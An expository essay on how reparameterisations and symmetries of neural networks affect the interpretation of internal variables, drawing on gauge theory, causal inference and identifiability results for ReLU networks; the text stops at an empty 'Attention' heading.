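# Reparameterisation and the Interpretation of Internal Variables in Learned Models

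## What reparameterisation is and why it bears on interpretation

In machine learning, a reparameterisation is an invertible change to a model's parameters or internal variables, with the rest of the model adjusted so that the outputs stay the same. An internal variable is any quantity that the model computes between input and output. People often explain a model by giving such a quantity a meaning, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the position of a ball. But if an equivalent version of the model has quite different numbers in the same place, some of that meaning may come from the choice of coordinates rather than from the model.

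### Networks and the tools for reading them

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights. The activations are the numbers a layer produces for a particular input, and each position in a layer's list of activations is a unit, or neuron. The examples below use the nonlinear function ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

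A layer with 500 units produces 500 numbers, which form a point in a 500-dimensional activation space. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for meaning in directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of units. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a "feature" as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. A direction is the simplest such structure.

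A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a weighted sum of activations. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about that property, but later layers may not use it.

To find out how a model uses an internal variable, researchers set the variable to a chosen value and let the rest of the model run. They commonly choose zero, the variable's average over a dataset, or its value on another input. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used the third option with a network that classifies sounds. They ran the network on a recording of rain but replaced the output of one early module with its output for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction switched.

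A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a standard interpretability tool, is a second model trained without labels to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises reconstruction error plus the total strength of the directions in use, and Barez and colleagues describe a loophole in this. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every dictionary vector is a reparameterisation that leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the strength penalty, with no fewer directions in use. Designers usually close the loophole by forcing every dictionary vector to length one, so the scale of a feature's strength is set by convention.

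### Two worked examples

The network 3·ReLU(2x) has one hidden unit. At x = 1, the unit's activation is 2 and the output is 6. Multiplying the incoming weight by ten and dividing the outgoing weight by ten gives 0.3·ReLU(20x). At x = 1, the activation is now 20, but the output is still 6, and the two networks' outputs agree at every other x. This works because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α, so we can replace (a, c) with (αa, c/α) in a network c·ReLU(ax) without changing the output. A negative α would fail because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

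Suppose an engineer had set an alarm to go off when the unit's activation exceeds 10. At x = 1, the alarm would go off in the rewritten network but not in the original, though the two networks behave identically. Other facts about the unit are unchanged. In both versions, its activation is zero for all x ≤ 0 and twice as large at x = 2 as at x = 1, and the product of the two weights is 6.

This can matter in practice. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) uses this same small network to examine a standard way of attaching error bars to predictions. The method sets a "prior precision", roughly how strongly it pulls the weights toward zero, to a value that depends on a² + c². That sum is 13 for the original weights and about 400 for the rewritten ones. With a single training input at x = 1 and noise of variance one, the paper's formula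 gives a precision of about 0.077 for the original weights and 0.0025 for the rewritten ones, a thirtyfold difference for the same function.

Reparameterisation can also change the angles between activation vectors. Suppose two inputs produce the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, is 1/√2, or 0.71. Stretching the second axis threefold changes the vectors to (1, 0) and (1, 3), and their cosine similarity to 1/√10, or 0.32. If the next layer originally computed 2h₁ + 3h₂, changing it to 2h₁ + h₂ keeps the outputs at 2 and 5. Cosine similarity therefore gives two different values for how similarly the network represents the two inputs, even though the outputs are the same.

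*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) gives the general rule that replacing the activations h with Dh and the readout W with WD⁻¹, where D is any invertible matrix, leaves the outputs unchanged. The new cosines are those of the old vectors under a different metric (the rule that assigns lengths and angles), G = DᵀD. If D is a rotation, G is the identity and the cosines stay the same, but if D stretches the space, they generally change. The general rule requires the next step to be linear. Where a ReLU acts directly on the coordinates, far fewer matrices preserve the outputs, and which ones do has to be proved for each architecture.

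One reply is to transform the metric along with the coordinates. In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) point out that weight space always has a metric, but people assume it is the identity, drop it from the notation, and then lose it when they change coordinates. The same repair works on activations. In the stretched space, weighting the second axis by one ninth in the inner product brings the cosine back to 0.71. This makes the cosine consistent across the two coordinate systems, but it gives no reason to trust the unstretched axes.

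Directions have a similar problem that is easier to miss. Barez and colleagues state the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that directions encode concepts, using one vector for two purposes. Projecting activations onto the vector measures the concept, and adding it to the activations promotes the concept. If that vector is (1, 1), then after the threefold stretch of the second coordinate, the vector that measures the same thing is (1, 1/3), while the vector that has the same effect when added is (1, 3), which points in a different direction. The claim that the direction that detects refusal is also the direction that causes it therefore depends on the choice of metric as well as on the network.

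### Three situations that are easy to confuse

An analyst can record the hidden activation of 3·ReLU(2x) in tenths, writing 20 where the computer stores 2. This changes the coordinates used to describe the network but not the network itself. Kristiadi and colleagues reserve the word "reparametrization" for this kind of change.

Alternatively, someone can overwrite the stored weights 2 and 3 with 20 and 0.3. The original and rewritten networks are then different points in the same weight space that compute the same function. Kristiadi and colleagues call the link between them a symmetry. The broader definition at the head of this section covers both situations because the algebra is the same, but the situations differ once training resumes. For the same error and step size, a small gradient step at x = 1 changes the output in proportion to a² + c², so the rewritten network's output changes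 about thirty times as much, and the two networks no longer compute the same function.

Such a family of interchangeable weights is often called a gauge freedom, a term from physics. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) attributes the symmetry to the parameter space rather than to the data or the task. The familiar rewritings don't account for every case in which different weights compute the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the example of a single unit ReLU(ax + b) with a = 0. It outputs zero everywhere whether b = 0 or b = −1, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other.

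Networks can also use different algorithms for the same task. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Some sort the list and check the result, while others count and look for duplicates. All reach at least 96% accuracy, but it would be odd to describe the two algorithms as reparameterisations of each other.

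This distinction is much harder to draw in networks that nobody designed by hand. The best-known dispute concerns modular addition, which is addition on a clock face (with 59 hours, in one set of experiments). Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that two architectures learn different methods, "Clock" and "Pizza". In Clock, the network places each number on a circle and combines the two angles into the angle of the sum, which requires multiplication. In Pizza, it adds the two points as vectors. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded trained examples of both networks and studied first-layer units as whole groups. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the disc that Pizza predicts. They conclude that both architectures implement the same algorithm.

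Researchers still distinguish Clock networks from Pizza networks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies Zhong and colleagues' statistic, which measures how the score of the correct answer varies, and finds values of 0.976 to 0.990 in its networks. The original report gave 0.85 for a Clock network and 0.17 for a Pizza one. These results don't flatly contradict each other, since the networks differ and one test examines the first layer while the other examines the output. But they suggest that whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on which part of them one examines. Sun and Toneva accept this, defining an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction and arguing that a definition without one is flawed.

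### Invariant under what?

A quantity is invariant if no change in a stated class alters its value. Rescaling changes the activation 2 but leaves the weight product 6 the same, so only the product is invariant under rescaling. Some non-invariant quantities change by a known rule, and Pal and Rai call these equivariant. They are still usable as long as everyone applies the rule.

The word "invariant" is incomplete until one names the class of changes. The larger the class, the less survives it:

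| Change to a layer's activations | What it preserves | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | Every activation value; all cosines | Which unit holds which value |
| Multiplying each unit by its own positive factor | Which units are at zero | Sizes of activations; cosines |
| Rotating the space | Lengths and cosines | The value of any single unit |
| Any invertible linear map | Whether some linear probe can separate two groups of inputs | Lengths, cosines, single units |
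| Any invertible map | Which inputs share the same activations | Nearly everything else, including whether a linear probe suffices |

One must also say what the changes hold fixed. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between preserving the network's function on all inputs, the training loss, the output on particular data, and an average over a distribution. If only the output at x = 1 counts, then ReLU(10x − 4) can replace 3·ReLU(2x), because both give 6. At x = 2, however, they give 16 and 12. If an explanation is tested only on a narrow set of inputs, many more alternatives may therefore fit than its author realises.

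### Physical, causal and implementational readings

"This unit represents the angle of the pendulum" can mean at least three things, and they don't stand or fall together.

On a physical reading, an internal variable stands for a quantity in the world. Suppose a network predicts a pendulum's motion, and one of its units matches the angle while another matches the angular speed. Multiplying the first unit by ten preserves this reading, because it only changes the scale, like switching from radians to degrees. Replacing the first unit with the sum of the two breaks the reading, because the angle can still be recovered from the two units together, but neither unit has to match it.

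A causal reading of a variable describes how the output changes when someone changes that variable. In 3·ReLU(2x), raising the activation by 1 raises the output by 3, but in the rewritten network it raises the output by 0.3. "Doubling the activation doubles the output" is true of both. The effect of setting a variable to zero can also depend on coordinates. If we add 5 to the activation and the next layer subtracts 5 before multiplying by 3, the function is unchanged. But setting the original variable to zero gives an output of 0, while setting the shifted one to zero gives −15. Replacing the variable by its average has the same effect in both versions. In general, one can translate an intervention along with the variables, but *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows that a plain "set this to zero" may become "copy the neighbouring variable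 into this one".

On the implementational reading, which is the most literal, the variable is a number stored in hardware. Redescribing the network doesn't change that number, but overwriting the weights does. At this level, even networks that are algebraically equivalent can produce different outputs. When Cain inserted an invertible matrix and its inverse into a small trained classifier of handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but rounding changed the output scores by up to about 0.000015. A large enough rescaling would cause a worse error, because the largest number the common 16-bit format can represent is 65,504, and an activation pushed past that overflows.

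A tenfold rescaling thus leaves the physical reading intact, changes the numbers in the causal reading, and replaces the stored value. Mixing two units disrupts the physical reading more, and a nonlinear change may disrupt the causal reading even more. Physicists were arguing long before neural networks existed about which readings survive which changes, and whether anything better than habit can justify ruling some changes out.

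## Arguments from physics and from the choice of causal variables

### The invariance rule

A physicist may assign the terminals of a nine-volt battery potentials of 0 and 9 volts, or of 100 and 109 volts. Both choices give the same predictions for every experiment on the circuit, because the electric field depends only on how the potential changes from place to place. The usual conclusion is that only the difference in potential is real and its absolute value is a convention.

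Møller-Nielsen (2016), in *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation*, uses the name Invariance Principle for the general rule that only quantities unchanged by a theory's symmetries are physically real. A symmetry here is a transformation that turns every solution of the theory's equations into another solution. For example, Newton's laws still hold if we add the same velocity to every particle in a Newtonian universe. This changes absolute velocities but not relative velocities or accelerations, so absolute velocity is not physically real under the principle. For the network 3·ReLU(2x), the principle would imply that the weight product 6 is real but the activation 2 is not.

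The invariant quantities can be hard to find. Physicists describe a magnetic field with a vector potential, A, which assigns an arrow to each point of space. Adding the gradient of any smooth function to A (a gauge transformation) leaves the magnetic field unchanged. In 1959 Aharonov and Bohm argued that A is nevertheless more than a calculating device. Suppose a beam of electrons splits, passes on both sides of a long coil and recombines at a screen. An ideal coil keeps its magnetic field inside, so the electrons travel only where the field is zero. Yet changing the current in the coil shifts the interference pattern on the screen.

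The shift depends on the total of A along a closed loop round the coil, and gauge transformations do not change that total. For example, if a loop has four points and A contributes 1, 2, 0 and 3 on the segments between them, the total is 6. A gauge transformation adds the change in some function along each segment. If the function has the values 0, 5, 1 and 2 at the four points, its changes are 5, −4, 1 and −2. All four contributions change, to 6, −2, 1 and 1, but they still total 6. The function's changes always sum to zero around a loop because it returns to its starting value.

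Physicists and philosophers still disagree about what this shows. If the potential at each point is real, the electron responds to something in its own location, but *The Aharonov-Bohm effect* (2025) notes that this account has to pick one of infinitely many equivalent potentials. According to *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (2021), Aharonov himself later criticised this approach because it explains a gauge-independent effect with a gauge-dependent quantity. Another approach treats only the loop quantities, called holonomies, as real. These are gauge-invariant, but each belongs to a whole loop and not to any point on it. *Is the world made of loops?* (2013) argues that there is no good reason to prefer them, since many loops serve equally well and choosing one is as arbitrary as choosing a potential. Wakamatsu (2025), in *Unveiling the role of vector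 potential in the Aharonov-Bohm effect*, argues that the potential contains an essentially unique gauge-invariant part, and that this part alone explains the shift. So people can agree on which quantity is invariant and still disagree about what it is and where it is. The same disagreement could arise over an invariant built from the weights of several layers.

### Does a symmetry settle what is real?

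If adding 100 volts everywhere changes nothing that anyone can observe, then on what Møller-Nielsen calls the interpretational view, we may conclude at once that the descriptions with and without the extra 100 volts represent the same state. He defends a "motivational" view instead. On this view, the symmetry gives us a reason to look for an account of reality on which the two descriptions are equivalent, but until someone has such an account, we must take them to describe different states.

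He worries that some explanations may depend on the suspect structure. Newton explained the behaviour of water in a spinning bucket by its rotation relative to absolute space. Someone who rejects absolute velocity but keeps Newton's formulation can't easily say what the water accelerates relative to. Galilean spacetime, a later reformulation, solves this problem by specifying which motions are unaccelerated without specifying which objects are at rest.

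A new formalism isn't always necessary. If all matter were three metres to the left, the distances between objects would be the same, and only the points of space they occupy would differ. Møller-Nielsen thinks it is enough here to say that points have no identity beyond their place in the pattern of spatial relations. By this standard, reordering the units in a layer needs no new account of the network, since it only moves the same pattern of weights to different positions. Rescaling does need one, because it changes the values of the weights, for example from 2 to 20. The toy network has a simple one. When a is positive, c·ReLU(ax) equals ca·ReLU(x), which contains the weights only as the product ca.

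Dewar (2017), in *Sophistication about Symmetries*, prefers to keep the extra structure. His simplest example is a theory on which every glove is either left-handed or right-handed, but not both. Swapping the two labels makes no difference. A "reduced" theory drops the labels and keeps only the relation of matching between gloves. It must then assume that if one glove matches another, the second also matches the first, which in the original theory follows from the definition of matching. In Dewar's "sophisticated" alternative, every model keeps the two categories, but "left" in one model is not treated as the same category as "left" in another. Models that differ only by the swap are then isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure. He treats electric potential similarly, letting it take values on a line that has distances but no zero.

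Dewar also warns that a reduced theory may be impossible to find. In a region with a hole, such as the space around the coil, the electromagnetic field doesn't determine all the invariants, because it leaves out the holonomies. One could build a theory from holonomies alone, but he calls it an open question whether anyone can write down a closed set of equations with exactly the right solutions.

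Bradley and Weatherall (2025), in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, doubt that reduction and sophistication differ in any important way for physical theories. Their remarks about the gloves matter more for networks. Someone who believes that a lone glove in an otherwise empty universe is still left- or right-handed needs the labels, whether or not there is a symmetry. A symmetry therefore counts against a piece of structure only when combined with a view about what the theory should express. March and Read (2025), in *What is this sophistication thing anyway?*, also relativise the issue by treating reduction and sophistication as relations between two theories rather than properties of one.

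Bradley and Weatherall also warn that a symmetry does not always justify merging the points it connects. Merging them can make sense when each point of a space represents a whole physical configuration. But merging the points of Newtonian spacetime this way would be absurd, because it would turn different places into one. An analyst could make the same mistake with a network. If swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, that is a reason to treat the weight settings before and after the swap as equivalent, but not to treat the two units as one.

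### Anyone can read a network's weights

The physics debate assumes that nobody can observe the difference between symmetry-related states. Møller-Nielsen points out that no experiment in a Newtonian universe could reveal an observer's absolute velocity. But anyone with a network's weight file can see whether the first weight is 2 or 20, and the two files are physically different objects. The two networks are indistinguishable only to someone limited to their inputs and outputs.

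Galileo's ship is a closer comparison. A passenger below deck can't tell whether the ship is at anchor or sailing smoothly, but a person on the shore can. The ship's motion relative to the shore is real, even though it makes no difference to anything in the cabin. A user who can only query a network is like the passenger, and an engineer with the weight file is like the person on the shore.

A defender of the invariance rule could reply that the aim is to explain the network's behaviour, and that the stored 2 is irrelevant to that. This is often right, but it depends on what we want to explain. The weight product is enough to explain why the network outputs 6 at x = 1, but to explain how the outputs will change in further training we need the individual weights, because they determine how far each gradient step moves the output. An engineer who compresses the weights into fewer bits also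 has to work with the stored values.

However, the claim that a unit represents a pendulum's angle needs more support than the fact that the unit has a readable value. If the only evidence is that the network predicts pendulums well, that evidence equally supports every rewriting of the network with the same outputs, including rewritings in which no unit matches the angle. The invariance rule therefore shows that this evidence is too weak for the claim, though not that the unit's value is unreal.

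### Which variables can be causes?

A similar problem arises in causal inference, where nobody doubts that the candidate variables exist. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the standard example, total cholesterol, in 2004. Total cholesterol is roughly the sum of LDL, which in their example raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 2·LDL − HDL. Raising total cholesterol by 10 through LDL then adds 20 to the risk, but raising it by 10 through HDL subtracts 10. The effect of raising total cholesterol therefore depends on how it is raised, even though any clinic can measure it.

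The same difficulty arises with linear probes. The instruction "set the probe's reading to 5" is ambiguous, because many different activation vectors give that reading and later layers may treat them differently. A common solution is to make the smallest change to the activations that produces the new reading, but which change is smallest depends on the metric.

James Woodward proposed criteria for choosing causal variables in 2016. He argued that good variables are well-defined targets for intervention, have unambiguous effects when manipulated, and can be set independently of one another. He also favoured variables whose causal relations are sparse and hold up when background conditions change. Total cholesterol does badly on these criteria. Because the criteria judge variables by how well they serve prediction and control, they can justify a choice of coordinates without showing that it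 is the only correct one.

In a paper on "green and grue" causal variables from the same year, Frederick Eberhardt asked how far such considerations go. The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would find "green" the contrived word. Spirtes had shown that two quite different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, and Eberhardt extended this result to linear causal models.

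Two descriptions of the same system can disagree about which variable is the cause, even when each uses only two variables. Let X be random, and let Y = X + E, where E is independent noise, so that X causes Y. The same system can be described using Y and the difference D = Y − X. D equals E, so it is also random, and Y = D + X. In this description, D causes Y and X is the noise.

Both descriptions fit the same data, but they differ on what it means to intervene on Y alone. In the original description, setting Y to 3 changes D but not X, whereas in the other it changes X but not D. Setting D to 0 in the new variables means copying X into Y in the old ones, a kind of translation that Zaghw and colleagues describe for networks. With a physical system, the available equipment may settle which description to use, for example if the only knob that controls Y does not affect X. With a network, an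 experimenter can make either intervention equally easily by overwriting activations, so the equipment gives no reason to prefer either description.

Under Principle A in *Reparametrization Invariance for non-parametric Causal Discovery* (Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2020), applying an invertible function to each observed variable must not change the conclusion about which one causes the other. If a car's horsepower affects its acceleration, it still does when we put both on logarithmic scales. Many standard methods violate this principle. For example, one family assumes that the effect equals a function of the cause plus independent noise, and a nonlinear change of scale generally breaks that form.

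Jørgensen and Hauberg's own method sorts the data by X and measures how much Y jumps between neighbouring points, then repeats this with the roles reversed. It takes the direction with the smaller jumps as the causal one. To respect Principle A, they run the test under many random changes of scale and treat disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. When the relationship is close to a straight line in both directions, the two scores tie and the method can't identify the causal direction.

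However, Principle A covers only changes to one variable at a time. It allows us to replace X by its logarithm but doesn't cover replacing X by Y − X, so it doesn't help with cholesterol or with the D and Y example. Rotating an activation space also mixes variables, so the principle doesn't cover that either.

### Is a latent variable a cause of the data?

Many generative models use unobserved variables z to account for data x, such as images. They give the probability of x as the integral of p(z)p(x|z) over all values of z. This formula does not require z to be the hidden causes of x, although people often describe it that way, and a model could fit the data very well with a z that means nothing.

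Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the problem with an autoencoder, which has one function that encodes x as z and another that decodes z back into x. Any invertible remixing of z leaves the reconstructions unchanged, as long as the decoder undoes it. One latent coordinate that stood for speech and another that stood for music may now each be a blend of the two. (Identifiability results say what extra data or assumptions would rule this out.)

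According to a more ambitious argument, z can't physically cause x even when z means something, because causes are physical and come before their effects, whereas z is an abstract summary of a situation at one moment. On this view, only particles and light cause a camera's pixel values. At most, we can say loosely that the summary at one moment causes the summary at the next.

The obvious counterexample is a camera filming a moving object, with z as the object's position, orientation and velocity. It seems useful to call z a cause of the pixels. If no forces act, one can predict the future z from the present z, but one can't predict future pixels from a single frame, because it doesn't show velocity. A defender of the argument can answer that the real cause is the full physical state a moment earlier, while the light was still on its way to the camera. Position, orientation and velocity also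 don't determine the colour of every pixel. In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, z is pure noise, so the causal reading doesn't apply.

The ambitious argument would lead to the strange conclusion that a rise in temperature doesn't melt ice, because temperature is also a summary of a great many particles. If a cause is something whose manipulation has a definite effect, a summary can be a cause. In the camera example, however, "z" could refer to the object's position or to the number the model uses to track it. Moving the object changes the pixels, but overwriting the number changes only what the model computes next, because the camera has already recorded the pixels. An experiment showing that z affects the model's output therefore doesn't show that z stands for a cause of the data.

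### Defining interpretability by symmetry

A recent proposal makes invariance part of the definition of interpretability. It grew out of a test in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), which compares two ways of getting an answer. In the first, an input is translated into the user's own terms and the user predicts the result. In the second, the model runs on the input and its output is translated into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if both ways always give the same answer.

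This test is too easy to pass if the translation has no limits. The paper accepts that every function is interpretable in principle, which resembles Putnam's and Searle's complaint that almost any object implements any computation under a liberal enough mapping. The test also can't be carried out exhaustively, because even a ten-by-ten black-and-white image has about 10³⁰ possible values.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, therefore add three conditions, and call all four "symmetries". The model's output must depend on a compressed set of variables that keeps everything relevant. Those variables must mean what the user means by them, so a translation may turn "black" into "noir" but not into "un". The model must also belong to a class that the user can reason about. They illustrate this last condition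 with a model that gives a high probability when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A researcher who can reason with bent lines can follow it, but a student who can reason only with straight lines can't, so the model is interpretable only to the researcher. They disqualify sparse autoencoders on the same grounds, because the route from the features to the output has no structure that a user could reason about.

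These conditions differ from the symmetries of electric potential. A physicist starts with the transformations that a theory allows and works out what they leave unchanged, whereas Barbiero and colleagues start with what a user needs and require the model to fit. Those needs do give a reason to prefer some variables over others, but a different user could justify different variables for the same network. Barbiero and colleagues also say that researchers can add further symmetries as new requirements emerge, which makes it hard to test their hypothesis that four are enough.

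Joshi and colleagues published a rebuttal, though they regard the proposal as complementary to their own work on what evidence can establish. They object that the proposal doesn't specify which failures of existing methods follow when a model violates a symmetry. They also see a risk of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers search only where it is easiest to look. A network may rely on structure that matches no human concept, and an approach built around human concepts could overlook that structure even if it changes the network's behaviour.

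*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, partly answers the first objection. It cuts the list to three symmetries and turns each into a constraint, so that researchers can measure how badly a model violates it or penalise violations in training. Language models built this way perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. For concepts, the constraint covers only the direction of change. Enlarging an apple must raise the model's score for "size", but the amount is as arbitrary as the choice between inches and centimetres. Rescaling therefore preserves a concept's meaning in this sense, as it preserves the physical reading of a unit.

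The streetlight objection is harder to answer. The follow-up requires that the user's concepts determine the output. A trained network that relies on anything outside the user's vocabulary would fail this requirement, so the failure would at least show that the vocabulary is missing something. Researchers would still need another method to find out what.

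## Theorems on the coordinates an architecture leaves free

For many kinds of network, mathematicians can work out exactly which rewritings leave the outputs unchanged. These rewritings differ between parts of a network, because they depend on what the next step does with the numbers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) holds that a claim about what a model computes, rather than about one set of weights, must at a minimum stay true under all of these rewritings. An analyst may also require it to stay true under other changes.

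### Linear layers

When a linear layer with matrix W₁ feeds directly into another with matrix W₂, Cain's rule applies in full. The second layer can undo any invertible change to the vector between them, so that vector has no preferred axes. Statisticians know a version of this as the rotation problem of factor analysis. The online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) suggests that if neural networks have this problem too, nobody should assign meanings to single units.

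Some properties of a chain of linear layers survive any change of basis at every layer, including the input and output. A standard theorem on what algebraists call quiver representations shows that the widths of the layers and the ranks of all products of consecutive matrices form a complete list of these invariants. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The ranks of the individual matrices don't determine the ranks of the products. Suppose W₁ keeps the first coordinate of a two-dimensional vector and deletes the second. The product W₂W₁ has rank 1 if W₂ does the same, but rank 0 if W₂ keeps the second coordinate and deletes the first, even though W₂ has rank 1 in both cases.

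The theorem uses bases in which every matrix contains only zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. In these bases, the chain splits into separate strands, each of which starts at one layer and continues unchanged until it stops at the same layer or a later one. Let r(i, j) be the rank of the map from layer i to layer j, where r(i, i) is the width of layer i and r(i, j) is zero if either index lies outside the chain. The number of strands that start at layer i and stop at layer j is r(i, j) − r(i−1, j) − r(i, j+1) + r(i−1, j+1). The ranks therefore determine the strands, and hence the chain up to a choice of basis at each layer. If we hold the input and output coordinates fixed, the product of the whole chain is also invariant.

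### If every smooth re-description counts

We could go further and allow any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse at each layer, as long as the neighbouring computations compensate. A layer's Jacobian at a point is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Changing the input and output coordinates multiplies the Jacobian by an invertible matrix on each side, which can change every entry but not the rank.

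Near a point where the Jacobian's rank r is constant, r is the only property of a single layer that survives relabelling. The constant rank theorem guarantees coordinates in which the layer copies its first r inputs and sets its remaining outputs to zero. Where the rank drops, some other properties also survive. The functions x² and x³ both have slope zero at x = 0, but x² folds the line over on itself and x³ doesn't, so no relabelling turns one into the other. With several layers, the ranks of the combined Jacobians also survive, as in the linear chain.

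The global invariants are topological. The points where x² + y² equals 1 form a circle, the points where x + y equals 1 form a line, and no smooth change of coordinates turns a circle into a line. Similarly, for functions on five values, no relabelling turns one that sends three values to one output and two to another into one that splits them four and one.

Near almost any point of any smooth layer, there are coordinates in which the layer only copies or deletes its inputs, which leaves very little to interpret. In a linear chain, such coordinates exist at every layer at once. They are also as sparse as possible. Researchers often search for coordinates in which each output depends on only a few inputs, and they take success as a sign that they have found real structure. Success is informative only if the permitted changes of coordinates are narrow enough that the search could have failed.

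### ReLU layers and privileged bases

Activation functions that act on each unit separately greatly restrict the possible changes of coordinates. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, define the intertwiner group of an activation function σ as the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for all z. The next layer can undo the change made by A by applying B⁻¹. Without a nonlinearity, the group contains every invertible matrix. For ReLU, it contains only reorderings and positive rescalings of the units, and for the sigmoid, it contains only reorderings.

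A rotation fails for ReLU because no matrix applied after ReLU can reproduce the effect of rotating before it. For example, ReLU turns the vector (0, −1) into (0, 0), which every matrix sends to itself. But rotating (0, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0).

Godfrey and colleagues also prove that one can recover the axes from the group. The ReLU group contains exactly the matrices that carry the set of positive axes to itself, and any finite set of rays that the whole group carries to itself must lie along the axes. A privileged basis, in the architectural sense, is what remains when the group is too small to mix the axes. (Optimisers may also favour some axes that the architecture doesn't, which is a matter for comparisons of trained networks.)

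Godfrey and colleagues looked for a practical consequence by rotating the activations of image classifiers and counting how many units matched a human concept. In a ResNet-50, where a ReLU acts on the layer they rotated, the share of interpretable units fell as the rotation grew. It did not fall in a modified ResNet-50 or a ConvNeXt model, neither of which has an activation function at that point. They suggest that this justifies studying single neurons in ReLU layers. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* remarks that the suggestion sounds "exactly backwards". But the argument that rotation makes axes arbitrary applies where the computation is linear, so it doesn't contradict theirs, which applies only at nonlinearities. A privileged axis also doesn't have to mean anything, since a ReLU unit can respond to five unrelated things and still be the same unit, up to scale, in every version of the network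 that the group allows.

### Identifiability and degeneracy

The intertwiner group contains the changes that leave the network's function unchanged for every setting of the weights, and particular settings may allow more. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) cites a 2020 proof that, in networks with one hidden layer, reordering and rescaling the hidden units are the only such changes for generic weights, meaning all weights outside a set of volume zero. The exceptions include networks with redundant units. For instance, if two units have identical incoming weights, any split of their total outgoing weight between them gives the same function.

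The same result fails for deeper ReLU networks, although people sometimes state it for ReLU networks in general. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two units in its input and hidden layers has an open set of identifiable weights, meaning that the weights remain identifiable after small changes. But the paper also constructs an open set of weights that are not identifiable, even though no unit can be removed.

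A tiny network shows how this can happen. Let the first unit compute h = ReLU(x) and the second ReLU(h − 1), so the output is ReLU(x − 1). The first unit bends at x = 0, but the second is off there, so the bend does not appear in the output. We can move the bend to x = −0.5 without changing the output by using h = ReLU(x + 0.5) and ReLU(h − 1.5). This does not require finely tuned weights. The change is also more than a rescaling of h, because h is twice as large at x = 2 as at x = 1 in the original network but only 1.67 times as large in the new one.

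Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that, in generic networks with two hidden layers, a first-layer bend can move only if no second-layer unit is active anywhere along it. They also build networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking only neighbouring pairs can miss some of a network's freedom. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a complete set of symmetries for deep ReLU networks, including some that span three or more layers, which tanh networks lack.

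Even a set of weights with volume zero can matter, because training does not pick weights at random. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, to argue that training favours degenerate networks, whose weights can vary more with little change in the loss. Suppose two weights, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1. If the loss is a², then b is free, and the region with loss below 0.0001 has area 0.04. If the loss is a² + b², that region is a disc with area 0.0003. A Bayesian learner that starts with no preference puts over a hundred times as much probability on the first region as on the second, and the ratio grows as the loss threshold falls.

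In general, the volume of the low-loss region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where ε is the loss threshold and λ is the "learning coefficient". λ is ½ for the degenerate loss and 1 for the other. The theory concerns Bayesian learners at the lowest possible loss with unlimited data, so applying it to gradient descent is an extrapolation. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that real networks are often not at a minimum. They propose measuring changes in the network's function instead of its loss, and keeping ε above zero so that near-degeneracy also counts.

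They describe three sources of this freedom. A layer's activations may never use some directions on the training data, which frees the weights that read those directions. The output may not depend on some directions, which frees the weights that write to them. Or several ReLU units may always switch on and off together. ReLU then either passes the whole group unchanged or sets it all to zero, so any invertible matrix with positive entries can mix the group without changing the output on the data. The more often units switch together in trained networks, the less reason the architecture gives for interpreting ReLU units individually.

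### Attention

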